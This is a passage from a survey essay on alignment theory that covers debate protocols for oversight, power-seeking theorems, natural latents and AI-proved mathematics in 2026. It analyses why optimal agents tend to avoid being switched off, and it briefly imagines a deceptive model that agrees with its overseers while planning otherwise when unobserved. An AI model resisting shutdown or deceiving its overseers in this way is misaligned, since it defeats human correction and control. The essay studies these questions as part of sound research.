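Suppose Alice splits the possible factors of the large number into ten ranges and claims of each one that it contains no factor. Exactly one range does contain a factor, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, which is consistent with his view that the number isn't prime. Alice has to bet against one of his estimates. If she says 90% is too low for some range, and a judge could settle the matter at once, she would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 one time in ten, for an average gain of zero. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw, because Alice can gain on average only if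 she knows something about it that he doesn't.

This rule can also defeat honest arguments. A dishonest Bob could bias every estimate slightly, and in a long chain of subclaims those small errors could add up to the wrong conclusion. The theorem therefore needs an assumption called stability. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are related.

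Suppose 400 of 600 studies find a drug effective, and the claim is that most do. At least 100 of those 400, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to undo the majority, so ρ = 4. In a mathematical proof with q steps, one failed step is enough to break the proof, so ρ = q. The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest Alice can recover small early losses when Bob's estimates finally conflict with each other or with the human judge's verdict.

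Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about Alice's average score:

- If some permitted strategy can answer every subclaim and produce a ρ-stable decomposition, each for all but a fraction γ of questions, then an honest Alice scores at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against every Bob, on all but a fraction 2γ of questions.
- For every Alice there exists a Bob who holds her average score to at most s/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where s is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is as small as we like. Bob's size is O(q2³ᑫnd²/η²), where n is the length of the question, and he may use Alice's own strategy as a component.

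So if both conditions hold on nearly all questions, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly at the equilibrium where she commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best response. Only the first part requires stability, because if Alice can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects her even when she is right.

The first version of this theorem was wrong. It defined stability using conditional probabilities of the subclaims, and three researchers who later became coauthors found the error. The corrected version, dated July 2026, uses each subclaim's overall probability.

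In the second part, Alice comes before Bob, so Bob may depend on her. The paper therefore advises developers to update Bob several times for each update to Alice. But the theorem only shows that a suitable Bob exists. The proof builds him by starting with equal probabilities and correcting them wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, which would take exponential computation to find, so nobody can run the construction. Whether ordinary training finds such a Bob is an empirical question.

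The bound on Bob's size also limits which arguments the theorem covers in practice. Stability helps most when a conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence, but the factor 2³ᑫ reaches about 10⁸⁹ with 99 studies. The paper treats q as a small constant, which doesn't suit its own example of a large scientific literature.

### Two open questions

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether stability is necessary. They want to know whether another protocol could accept Alice's answer when she can solve every subproblem but knows only unstable ways to combine them. They also believe that a guarantee can hold only on average over questions, but leave open how to make this precise.

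If debate works without stability, developers could use it to supervise long exact arguments, such as proofs about code. If stability is necessary, they should reward AI systems for giving redundant evidence and send exact arguments to a proof assistant, as the paper suggests. The second question matters because a system that is right on 99% of questions could still be wrong on the few where an error would be catastrophic.

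*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) made substantial progress towards settling both. All four authors also worked on the corrected 2025 paper. In their protocol, Alice labels each subclaim true or false. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument. Suppose Alice says that 400 of 600 studies support the drug, but at most half do. Then at least 100 of those 400 labels are wrong, so a random pick from the 400 finds a wrong one at least a quarter of the time.

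Over d rounds, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 subclaims per claim, five rounds and ρ = 4, he should catch a lie about once in a thousand debates, while the full tree has 9.5 billion leaves. The guarantee holds for every question, which disproves the belief that only an average-case guarantee was possible. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable.

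Li and colleagues prove a lower bound to show why stability is necessary. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and its final questions are all different, Bob and the judge together need a number of human judgements proportional to ρᵈ to tell reliably whether the conclusion is true. This count includes Bob's predictions of what people would say, so it doesn't contradict the 2023 theorem, in which the judge asks a constant number of questions but Bob goes through the whole argument.

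For a mathematical proof, ρ = q, and debate saves no work compared with checking every step. Barnes and Christiano wrote in 2020 that we may be able to trust only arguments that are small enough for us to search for a flaw, or robust enough to be right unless they contain many flaws. The new results make that restriction precise without removing it.

### Is a person an oracle?

The lower bound assumes that Bob and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. Li and colleagues say that all earlier theoretical work on debate makes the same assumption, and that further progress requires relaxing it. Well-known results about a single prover avoid similar limits by using the code of the check itself, but nobody has the code for human judgement, and Li and colleagues find it implausible that those methods could be adapted to it. A more modest approach is to limit the task.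 *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) drops the second debater and studies what one untrusted system can prove to a judge with an oracle. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) notes that efficient checking is impossible for arbitrary computations with an oracle, so it considers only robust ones.

Critics object that a person is less reliable than an oracle. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the human as a verifier who may carry out a check incorrectly. Its guarantees therefore depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. Somebody has to supply both error rates for each application.

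Research on debate partly answers this objection. The random oracle in the 2023 paper allows for disagreement between raters, and the stability requirement rules out arguments that a few bad judgements could overturn. But neither deals with questions that most people get wrong in the same way. The paper raises the question of whether debate can verify some class of computations when the oracle errs on an arbitrary set of questions, provided the set is limited in size.

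The answer can't be yes for every computation, because if the result depends on one judgement and the oracle gets it wrong, no protocol that relies on the oracle can recover. A yes is plausible for redundant arguments, since Alice would need 100 misjudged studies to overturn the majority in the drug example. But a yes would help real training only if human errors were scattered. If people misjudge every study with a particular subtle flaw, Alice can collect 100 of those, and training rewards her for finding them. The 2025 paper lists systematic human error among the problems future protocols need to address.

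*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises a different objection, arguing that learning should be central to any theory of scalable oversight. The PSPACE result assumes that the AI system can already solve the problem, whereas a real system has to learn to solve it from the judge's verdicts. The equilibrium theorem of 2025 only partly answers this objection, because it describes where training would end up if it converged but does not show that it will converge.

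*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarises three studies with real judges that compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system or person argues for an answer and takes questions from the judge. Judges were more accurate under debate than under consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. These results give some support to the 2018 claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell. They don't test the theorems, which concern debaters trained to play almost as well as possible.

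## Theorems on power-seeking, natural latents and agreement, and what they show

The debate theorems are about debaters who play almost perfectly. The best-known power-seeking theorem is also about ideal agents, and readers have often applied it to real AI systems.

Nick Bostrom and others argued that an agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, acquires resources and prevents interference, so intelligent agents with very different goals would all seek power. Sceptics replied that this idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, projects human drives onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) tried to clarify the dispute by defining "power" and "tend to" mathematically.

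### An agent with an off switch

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions, and probabilities for which state follows each action. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight given to later rewards. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the total discounted reward.

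Here is a smaller example. From its starting state, an agent can either switch itself off, which is permanent, or walk into a hallway. From the hallway it must enter room A or room B, where it stays forever. Suppose we don't know the reward function, so we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the agent is very patient (γ close to 1), only the final state matters. Switching off is then optimal when "off" has the highest reward of the three final states, which happens a third of the time. Walking into the hallway is optimal the other two thirds.

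Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the largest discounted total the agent can collect from s onwards and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which it can no longer affect. The average E is over reward functions, and the factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single reward. The off state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random reward. The hallway has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two. An action seeks power if it leads to states with higher POWER on average, so walking into the hallway seeks more power than switching off.

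These figures depend on how we draw the rewards. If only the off state ever carried a reward, it would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore also count rearrangements of the rewards. Any three different numbers can be assigned to "off", A and B in six ways. Two of these give "off" the largest number and the other four give it to a room, so twice as many assignments favour the hallway.

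The main theorem generalises this count to agents that maximise their average reward over time. Suppose the long-run outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with the states relabelled. Then, under some technical conditions, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. Many environments with an off switch have this structure, because a switched-off agent has only one future. With 99 rooms instead of two, staying on is optimal for 99% of the assignments.

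The result depends on how patient the agent is. If γ = 0, the agent considers only the next state, so "off" and "hallway" are equally likely to be better when rewards are random.

### From "most reward functions" to real systems

The theorem answers the sceptical objection that an agent would tend to stay on only if someone gave it a survival instinct. The tendency comes from the layout of the environment. "Most" in the theorem refers to reward functions, within environments that have the right symmetry, so the theorem does not support a claim about most environments. An unsigned online summary, *Instrumental Convergence*, overstates the result when it describes it as a proof that optimal policies tend to seek power "in most environments" and as "mathematical validation" of the thesis.

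Theorems about optimal policies don't establish claims about trained networks, which are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues noted this and hoped that later work would close the gap. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) replaces optimality with a much weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing some parameter, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to others. This condition covers any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes.

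The weaker condition makes the theorem more general, but it also shows that the result has little to do with intelligence. In the off-switch example, the lowest number belongs to a room in four of the six assignments, so an agent that deliberately picks the worst available outcome also stays on in those four. The tendency arises because there are more ways to stay on than to be off.

Whether trained networks are retargetable in this sense depends on training. If a network learning by trial and error never enters room B, raising the reward for B will not send it there. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), therefore predicts only that, insofar as learned policies optimise the reward they were trained on, they will tend to seek power for most settings of that reward. Turner later argued that learned policies usually do not optimise that reward,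 because reward shapes a network during training but is not, in general, a goal that the trained network pursues.

Developers also don't pick reward functions at random. In the example, a third of the assignments make switching off optimal. A developer who wants an agent that switches off would look for one of those, and the theorem does not show that they are hard to find. It does suggest that a developer who gives no thought to the off switch is unlikely to get one by luck.

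An agent can also keep its options open without taking power from people, as when it walks into a hallway. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines whether these theorems make it more likely that AI will soon threaten humanity's existence. His later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the thesis, on which agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. He concludes that none of the leading defences establishes this version.

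Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* points to a similar conclusion. He asks what an agent would choose if its desires were selected at random, and finds biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving its present desires, and leaving itself more options later. He considers this weak support at best for Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the thesis in its title has some truth but may predict little, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. Medical training and a bank job, for example, open up different options, and which gives more power depends on what the person wants to do. The paper makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. One explanation is that absolute power would include every other option, so it ranks first whatever the goal.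 The thesis is therefore most informative about the extreme case that people worry about, but only once an agent is already close to having such power.

### Would another mind share our concepts?

Any solution to ELK needs some correspondence between the predictor's concepts and human ones. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can guarantee that its concepts are contained in another agent's.

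They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make exactly the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ by a hidden variable, called a latent. Equal predictions don't force equal latents, because very different models can fit the same observations. A latent Λ is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
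- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas is a good example. We can measure it in any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once we know it, we learn nothing more about one portion from the details of another far away.

The main theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on all predictions about X₁ and X₂ and that both of their latents satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

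If Alice's latent is natural, it can be read off from X₁ and also from X₂, so it is information that the two share. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must determine hers. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once we know X₁, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Alice's guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers then requires her latent to be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

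Natural latents don't always exist. Let X₁ be a fair coin flip and let X₂ match it 90% of the time. All four combinations can occur, so only a constant can be determined with certainty from either coin alone, and a constant doesn't explain why the coins usually match. Wentworth and Lorell therefore also prove approximate versions, in which the conditions may fail by a small amount, measured in bits.

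The theorem assumes that Alice already has a natural latent and shows what follows, so it does not prove that different minds must arrive at the same concepts. The online version, *Natural Latents*, says in its conclusion that convergence was not the paper's main focus. It predicts that many minds will use natural latents when they exist, since these are the smallest latents that explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. It cites observational evidence for convergence, such as babies learning words from a handful of examples and separately trained neural networks developing similar internal representations.

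The assumption of identical predictions also matters more than it seems to. Wentworth and Lorell give a counterexample in which two agents' predictions are very close but their natural latents are not.

For ELK, it also matters that one latent can be a function of another without being easy to compute from it. If Bob's latent is a cryptographically scrambled copy of Alice's, his determines hers, but there may be no practical way to unscramble it. This is a more extreme form of the concern in the 2021 report that the dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones could be enormous.

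The approximate version also measures errors on average. Suppose the diamond is in the vault half the time, and the video is wrong about it once in a million cases because of tampering. Someone who has seen the video then has about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty left about the diamond. An average-case guarantee that tolerates errors of this size can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, which differ only in those rare cases.

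### A $500 conjecture, a wrong proof and a correct one

The redundancy condition above is strict because it requires each part of the world to determine the latent. For example, let X₁ be the first 500 of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias, and let X₂ be the rest. The bias explains everything the two halves have in common. Each half gives a similar estimate of the bias, but neither determines it to ten decimal places.

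Wentworth and Lorell therefore had two definitions. Write I(A; B | C) for the information, in bits, that A provides about B when C is already known, and H(A | B) for the uncertainty about A that remains when B is known. Both definitions require I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε, which is approximate mediation. They differ in the redundancy conditions:

- A stochastic natural latent needs I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε. Once we know one half, the other adds little about Λ.
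- A deterministic natural latent needs H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε. Either half leaves almost no doubt about Λ.

The deterministic kind gives much cleaner guarantees of translation, but the stochastic kind covers more cases. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with error ε, a deterministic one exists with error roughly ε. They would then not have to choose between the two kinds. In the coin example, rounding the bias might produce the deterministic latent, but coarser rounding makes the rounded value easier to determine and worse at explaining what the halves have in common.

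The word "roughly" leaves this semi-formal. They would accept 2ε or 3ε, and anything much larger would be a judgement call. A formal version needs one constant C that works for every distribution. If C may depend on the distribution, the claim is trivial. A latent that never varies satisfies both redundancy conditions perfectly and has finite mediation error, so whenever ε > 0, a large enough C makes Cε at least as large as that error. The case ε = 0 is easy to prove.

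On 22 August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and closed the bounty. The proof relied on a lemma from an earlier post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The lemma replaces Λ with a random value drawn from Λ's conditional distribution given one of the two observations. The new latent satisfies one redundancy condition exactly, and according to the lemma, its error on the other is at most nine times the original error.

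To prove this, they first shrank all the errors by replacing Λ with a constant most of the time. They then used an approximation that is valid only when the two probabilities being compared have a ratio close to 1. They believed that small errors were enough, but shrinking the errors this way doesn't change the ratio. For example, 0.0002 and 0.0004 differ by a factor of two, just as 0.2 and 0.4 do.

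Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake in October 2025, after about 20 hours of trying to understand the proof and improve its constant. They also had a counterexample in which the error grew by a factor of more than ten. With Lorell's help, they strengthened it to make the factor arbitrarily large, which showed that the lemma was false for any constant. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples in their own computer searches but had attributed them to numerical error. They soon thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

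The conjecture could still be true, and the translation theorem did not depend on it. The failed proof had supported only the claim that working with deterministic latents loses no generality.

*Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 31 October 2025) repaired the lemma by measuring errors with the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Unlike the original measure, the new one obeys the triangle inequality, which prevents two small errors from adding up to a large one. With this measure, each of the new latent's errors is at most five times the sum of the original latent's errors. Lorell was not sure that the new measure was the right one, and the bounty concerned the old one.

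*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Harwood and Gillen, January 2026) reports strong numerical evidence for the original conjecture. For each distribution, they searched for the best stochastic latent and the best deterministic latent, and the total deterministic error was never more than about 1.82 times the total stochastic error. They also had an almost complete proof for two fair coins with any correlation. They had no good ideas for a general proof and suggested that an automated theorem prover might find one within a year or two.

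About seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell announced a proof he had produced with AI models and checked in Lean. It shows that there is a constant C such that every distribution over two variables with finitely many values has a deterministic latent whose total error is at most C times that of any stochastic latent. The constant in this proof was 1,771. Other contributors have since lowered it to 96, and one reported a proof that it can't be lower than 1.948. That is above the highest ratio Harwood and Gillen had found, so the worst cases lay outside their searches.

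With C = 1,771, the theorem is true but gives little practical information. If X₁ and X₂ are single bits, a constant latent already has a total error of at most 1 bit. The bound improves on that only when the stochastic error is below 1/1,771, or about 0.0006 bits. With C = 96, the threshold is about 0.01 bits. The formal conjecture is settled, but meeting the bounty's informal request for "roughly ε" would require reducing the constant to a single digit.

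The result removes a technical caveat from the theory of natural latents. Whatever the value of C, it remains an open question whether people and AI systems actually use natural latents.

### Alignment as agreement

Aran Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) treats alignment as a communication problem among N agents, some human and some artificial, with M objectives. Each agent has its own information and estimates how well each objective is met. The agents count as aligned if, with probability at least 1 − δ, their estimates for every objective are within ε of one another.

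Nayebi proves a lower bound on the number of bits the agents must exchange to reach this state. The bound grows with both M and N, and it holds however rational the agents are and however much computing power they have. It is a worst-case result, meaning that for some objectives and private information, no procedure can use fewer bits.

For example, suppose Alice knows a number chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, and Bob has to estimate it to within 0.01. She has to tell him which of 50 equal intervals contains it, which takes about 5.6 bits. For a million unrelated numbers, she needs about 5.6 million bits. A faster computer doesn't help Bob, because he lacks the information and can't deduce one number from another.

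Agreeing on a single objective can take little communication. Aaronson showed in 2005 that two agents who start from the same prior beliefs can nearly agree on a quantity after a conversation whose length doesn't depend on how much they know. Agreement becomes much harder when there are many objectives, and Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, so people will have to decide which objectives matter most.

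That conclusion assumes that human values consist of a huge number of unrelated objectives, which the theorem does not show. An AI system that learns someone objects to being robbed on Monday can infer that they would also object on Tuesday. Even a million unrelated questions would take one person about 116 days to answer at ten seconds each, which is slow but possible. Answering a trillion would be infeasible, but nobody has counted how many unrelated objectives people have. A system that can ask before it acts also doesn't need every answer in advance.

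The larger difficulty is that Nayebi's definition of agreement doesn't cover what most people in the field worry about. It compares agents' estimates, not what they do with them, so a deceptive model could agree with its overseers about every objective, and predict exactly what they want, while planning to do something else once nobody is checking. Procedures for reaching agreement also rely on agents reporting their estimates honestly, but a human simulator's reports would match the overseers' beliefs from the start, even after a theft.

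## What AI provers and proof assistants can settle

The theorem about natural latents is the clearest case so far of AI models helping to settle a conjecture from alignment research. In 2026, AI provers (AI systems that produce proofs or counterexamples) also settled much better-known conjectures in pure mathematics. In several of those cases, people still had a lot of work to do after the proof existed.

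### Two disproofs

Suppose we place n points on a plane. How many pairs of them can be exactly distance 1 apart? A square grid gives about 2n pairs. Paul Erdős, who posed the question in 1946, found a rescaled grid that does slightly better. He conjectured that the number can't grow faster than n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved this by showing that:

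There exists a δ > 0 such that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) pairs at distance 1.

Since δ is chosen before n, it can't shrink as n grows. If n were chosen first, even the square grid would satisfy the statement. The model's proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton showed that 0.014 works. With that value, n^(1+δ) exceeds 2n only when n is above about 3 × 10²¹.

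This counterexample is an infinite family of arrangements, so checking it requires following a long argument from algebraic number theory. A group of outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper to explain it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who promotes the use of proof assistants, recalls in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that he first asked whether anyone had formalised it in Lean, and nobody had.

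The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found in July, is much easier to check. The conjecture is about maps given by polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches space near each point, and if the determinant is never zero, the map doesn't fold or crush space anywhere. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is a nonzero constant always has a polynomial inverse. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a map that has no inverse. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reproduces his post, which gives the three outputs of the map:

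- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends (1, −1, 5), (−1, 2, 8) and (0, 2, −16) all to the same point, (0, 2, 0), so it has no inverse. At the first point, xy = −1 and 1 + xy = 0, so the three outputs are 0, −1 + 3 = 2, and 2 + 3 − 5 = 0.

The result disproves the Jacobian conjecture in every dimension above two but leaves the two-dimensional case open, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said the result gives the "how" without the "why".

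### Results faster than people can read them

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem in complexity theory. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release did not endorse the findings.

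Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but about half of the results appeared without full verification. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Some of the rest may be correct but hard to use. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

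Later in October, OpenAI published a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that certain problems about logical formulas take exponential time in the worst case. If the disproof holds up, P could still differ from NP. But it would be a warning about conditional results, such as the one on backdoors in Boolean circuits, because they are only as reliable as their hardness assumptions.

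A Lean proof removes most doubts about the logic, but it may not prove what people think it does. OpenAI released a Lean proof with its September paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean check supports the result but not the paper's argument for it.

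Before releasing a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, OpenAI asked five physicists to judge it. They checked that the statement in Lean, backed by about a million lines of code, matches the first half of the official problem. They also wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports.

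The largest case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of primes. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof that he had produced with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it after four checks:

1. The statement is right. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
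2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several independent proof checkers accepted it.

Only the first of these needed mathematical judgement, and experts had supplied it before anyone had a proof to defend. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's prize rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Alpöge also claimed a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but the verified proof covers only one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

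Claude's explanation in ordinary language was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge chose not to release it. Buzzard, who helped verify the result, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that "we just don't know what the proof is".

### Where AI search fell short

In 2026, people also disproved a conjecture that AI systems had failed to resolve. The Merzon–Smirnov conjecture, about ten years old, concerns Schubert polynomials, which are studied in algebraic combinatorics. David Anderson, Greta Panova and Leonid Petrov found the first counterexample at n = 17, just beyond the reach of earlier exhaustive searches. They combined better computational methods with new theory, according to the University of Virginia's *Mathematicians Outperform AI in Solving a Combinatorics Problem* (2026). That was in April, before the disproofs above, so it is weak evidence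 of what later models could have done.

Elliptic curves are a more recent example. These are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and the rank of a curve measures how many independent fractional solutions it takes to generate all the others. From 2024 the record was a rank of at least 29. In 2026, AI-assisted searches found thousands of curves of rank at least 30 or 31 and three of rank at least 32, after checking perhaps 10¹⁹ candidates. Nobody knows whether there is a highest possible rank, and more examples can't answer that, because each one can only raise the record. Mathematicians quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* think an answer would require a new idea, and they see no sign that any person or computer has it.

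Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* sorts most AI results into two groups: counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove, and new applications of known techniques. The Riemann proof may fit neither group. Jonathan Keating of Oxford thought at first glance that it used completely different ingredients from OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker result, but mathematicians may need months or years to find out what is new in it.

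### A valid proof of the wrong statement

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of mathematical statements written in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. The collection contains 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open research conjectures. Most of the rest are solved problems or simple tests of the definitions. One of the open conjectures is the Hadamard conjecture, Matolcsi's example of a fact that may have no short explanation. Its smallest open case is a matrix of size 668.

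Anyone can attempt the problems, and Lean checks whether a proof is valid. In early runs on a modest budget, three AI provers solved none of 100 open statements chosen at random. The collection now lists 17 of those 100 as solved. Thirteen have formal proofs and one follows from another new result. The other three had been solved long before, but the maintainers hadn't known. OpenAI researchers made a similar mistake in October 2025 when they claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions.

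A harder problem is that the Lean statement may not say what its author meant. *Formal Conjectures* calls this a misformalisation. Here is an invented example. Suppose somebody wants to prove that if every patch lowers a system's risk of failure, the risk eventually falls below one in a thousand. They let "risk k" be the risk after k patches and write in Lean:

`theorem low_risk (risk : ℕ → ℝ) (h : ∀ k, risk k < risk (k - 1)) : ∃ k, risk k < 0.001`

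The hypothesis h is supposed to mean that each patch leaves the risk lower than it was one patch earlier. But in Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 = 0. For k = 0, the hypothesis becomes "risk 0 < risk 0", which is impossible. Anything follows from an impossible hypothesis, even that the risk falls below zero, so an AI prover can derive the intended conclusion in one step and Lean will accept the proof.

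The hypothesis should be "risk (k + 1) < risk k" for every k. The theorem is then false, because the risk could start at 60% and keep falling towards 50% without ever reaching it. The faulty version can be proved because nothing satisfies its hypothesis, so a simple safeguard is to ask for one example that does.

Real errors in the collection are similar. One definition required all coefficients of a polynomial to be odd. Lean also counts the coefficients above the polynomial's highest power, which are zero and therefore even, so no polynomial qualified. Another definition required the number of group elements reachable in n steps to be at most a constant times a power of n, and it included n = 0, where that bound is usually zero.

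The maintainers have fixed 291 misformalisations. Of these, 48% misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a hypothesis or using the wrong quantifier. Another 35% came from overlooking how Lean represents something, as in the invented example. In about 8%, the source relied on a convention that experts take for granted. In 16 cases, the source itself contained the mistake, including an Erdős problem that was trivial as written because it lacked an upper bound.

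AI provers also help to find these errors. The maintainers regularly run provers on the collection, and when one settles an open statement, they check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. They say that these runs mainly reveal misformalisations.

Errors remain even after review. An audit of 100 statements from one of the benchmark's test sets, which contains no open conjectures, found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven had minor changes, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. These errors matter little for a benchmark, because most of them don't make a problem easier. But if somebody plans to rely on a single safety theorem, a 3% chance that it is weaker than it looks would be serious.

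Using a statement that people have already vetted also protects against a more tempting error, adjusting the claim to suit the proof. *Formal Conjectures* already contained the Jacobian conjecture when Alpöge announced his counterexample, so others could confirm the result against a statement that nobody had written to fit it. OpenAI used the collection's Navier–Stokes statement for the same purpose, with only small technical changes.

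### If solving becomes cheap

The essay *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* argues that if AI makes mathematical problems easy to solve, posing the right problems becomes the bottleneck. It also argues for requiring formal verification of the solutions.

Some evidence suggests that solving open math problems with AI is becoming cheap. OpenAI announced ten results in August, and the tokens needed to find them would have cost about $2,000 in total, according to a company statement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That figure excludes failed attempts on other problems, writing up the results and checking them. Two of the ten used recent ideas from other mathematicians without proper citation, according to experts who spoke to Scientific American. So a problem may be cheap to solve partly because people have already done much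 of the work, and alignment conjectures have little existing work to build on.

The case for requiring formal verification looks stronger. If Wentworth and Lorell's wrong proof about natural latents had been written in Lean, it would have failed at the faulty step. AI provers could produce proofs far faster than a small field can read them, so an error might go unnoticed for years. But formal verification would not help if the definitions were wrong.

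Publishing questions for AI provers may have a downside. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, warned in September (quoted in Willison, 2026) that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve it first. He fears that researchers will stop sharing promising directions. Alignment researchers have less reason to keep a finished conjecture to themselves, since they mainly want the answer. But they could still lose credit for an idea they shared early, and a race to solve the first version of a conjecture might end with a trivial solution.

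In 2026 a mathematician proposed formalising existing AI safety mathematics in Lean. The proposal was posted on Manifund, a website where people pledge money to projects. Candidates include work by Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and LawZero, and older work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The main rule is that a person writes the definitions, theorems and conjectures without AI assistance, while AI systems write most of the proofs.

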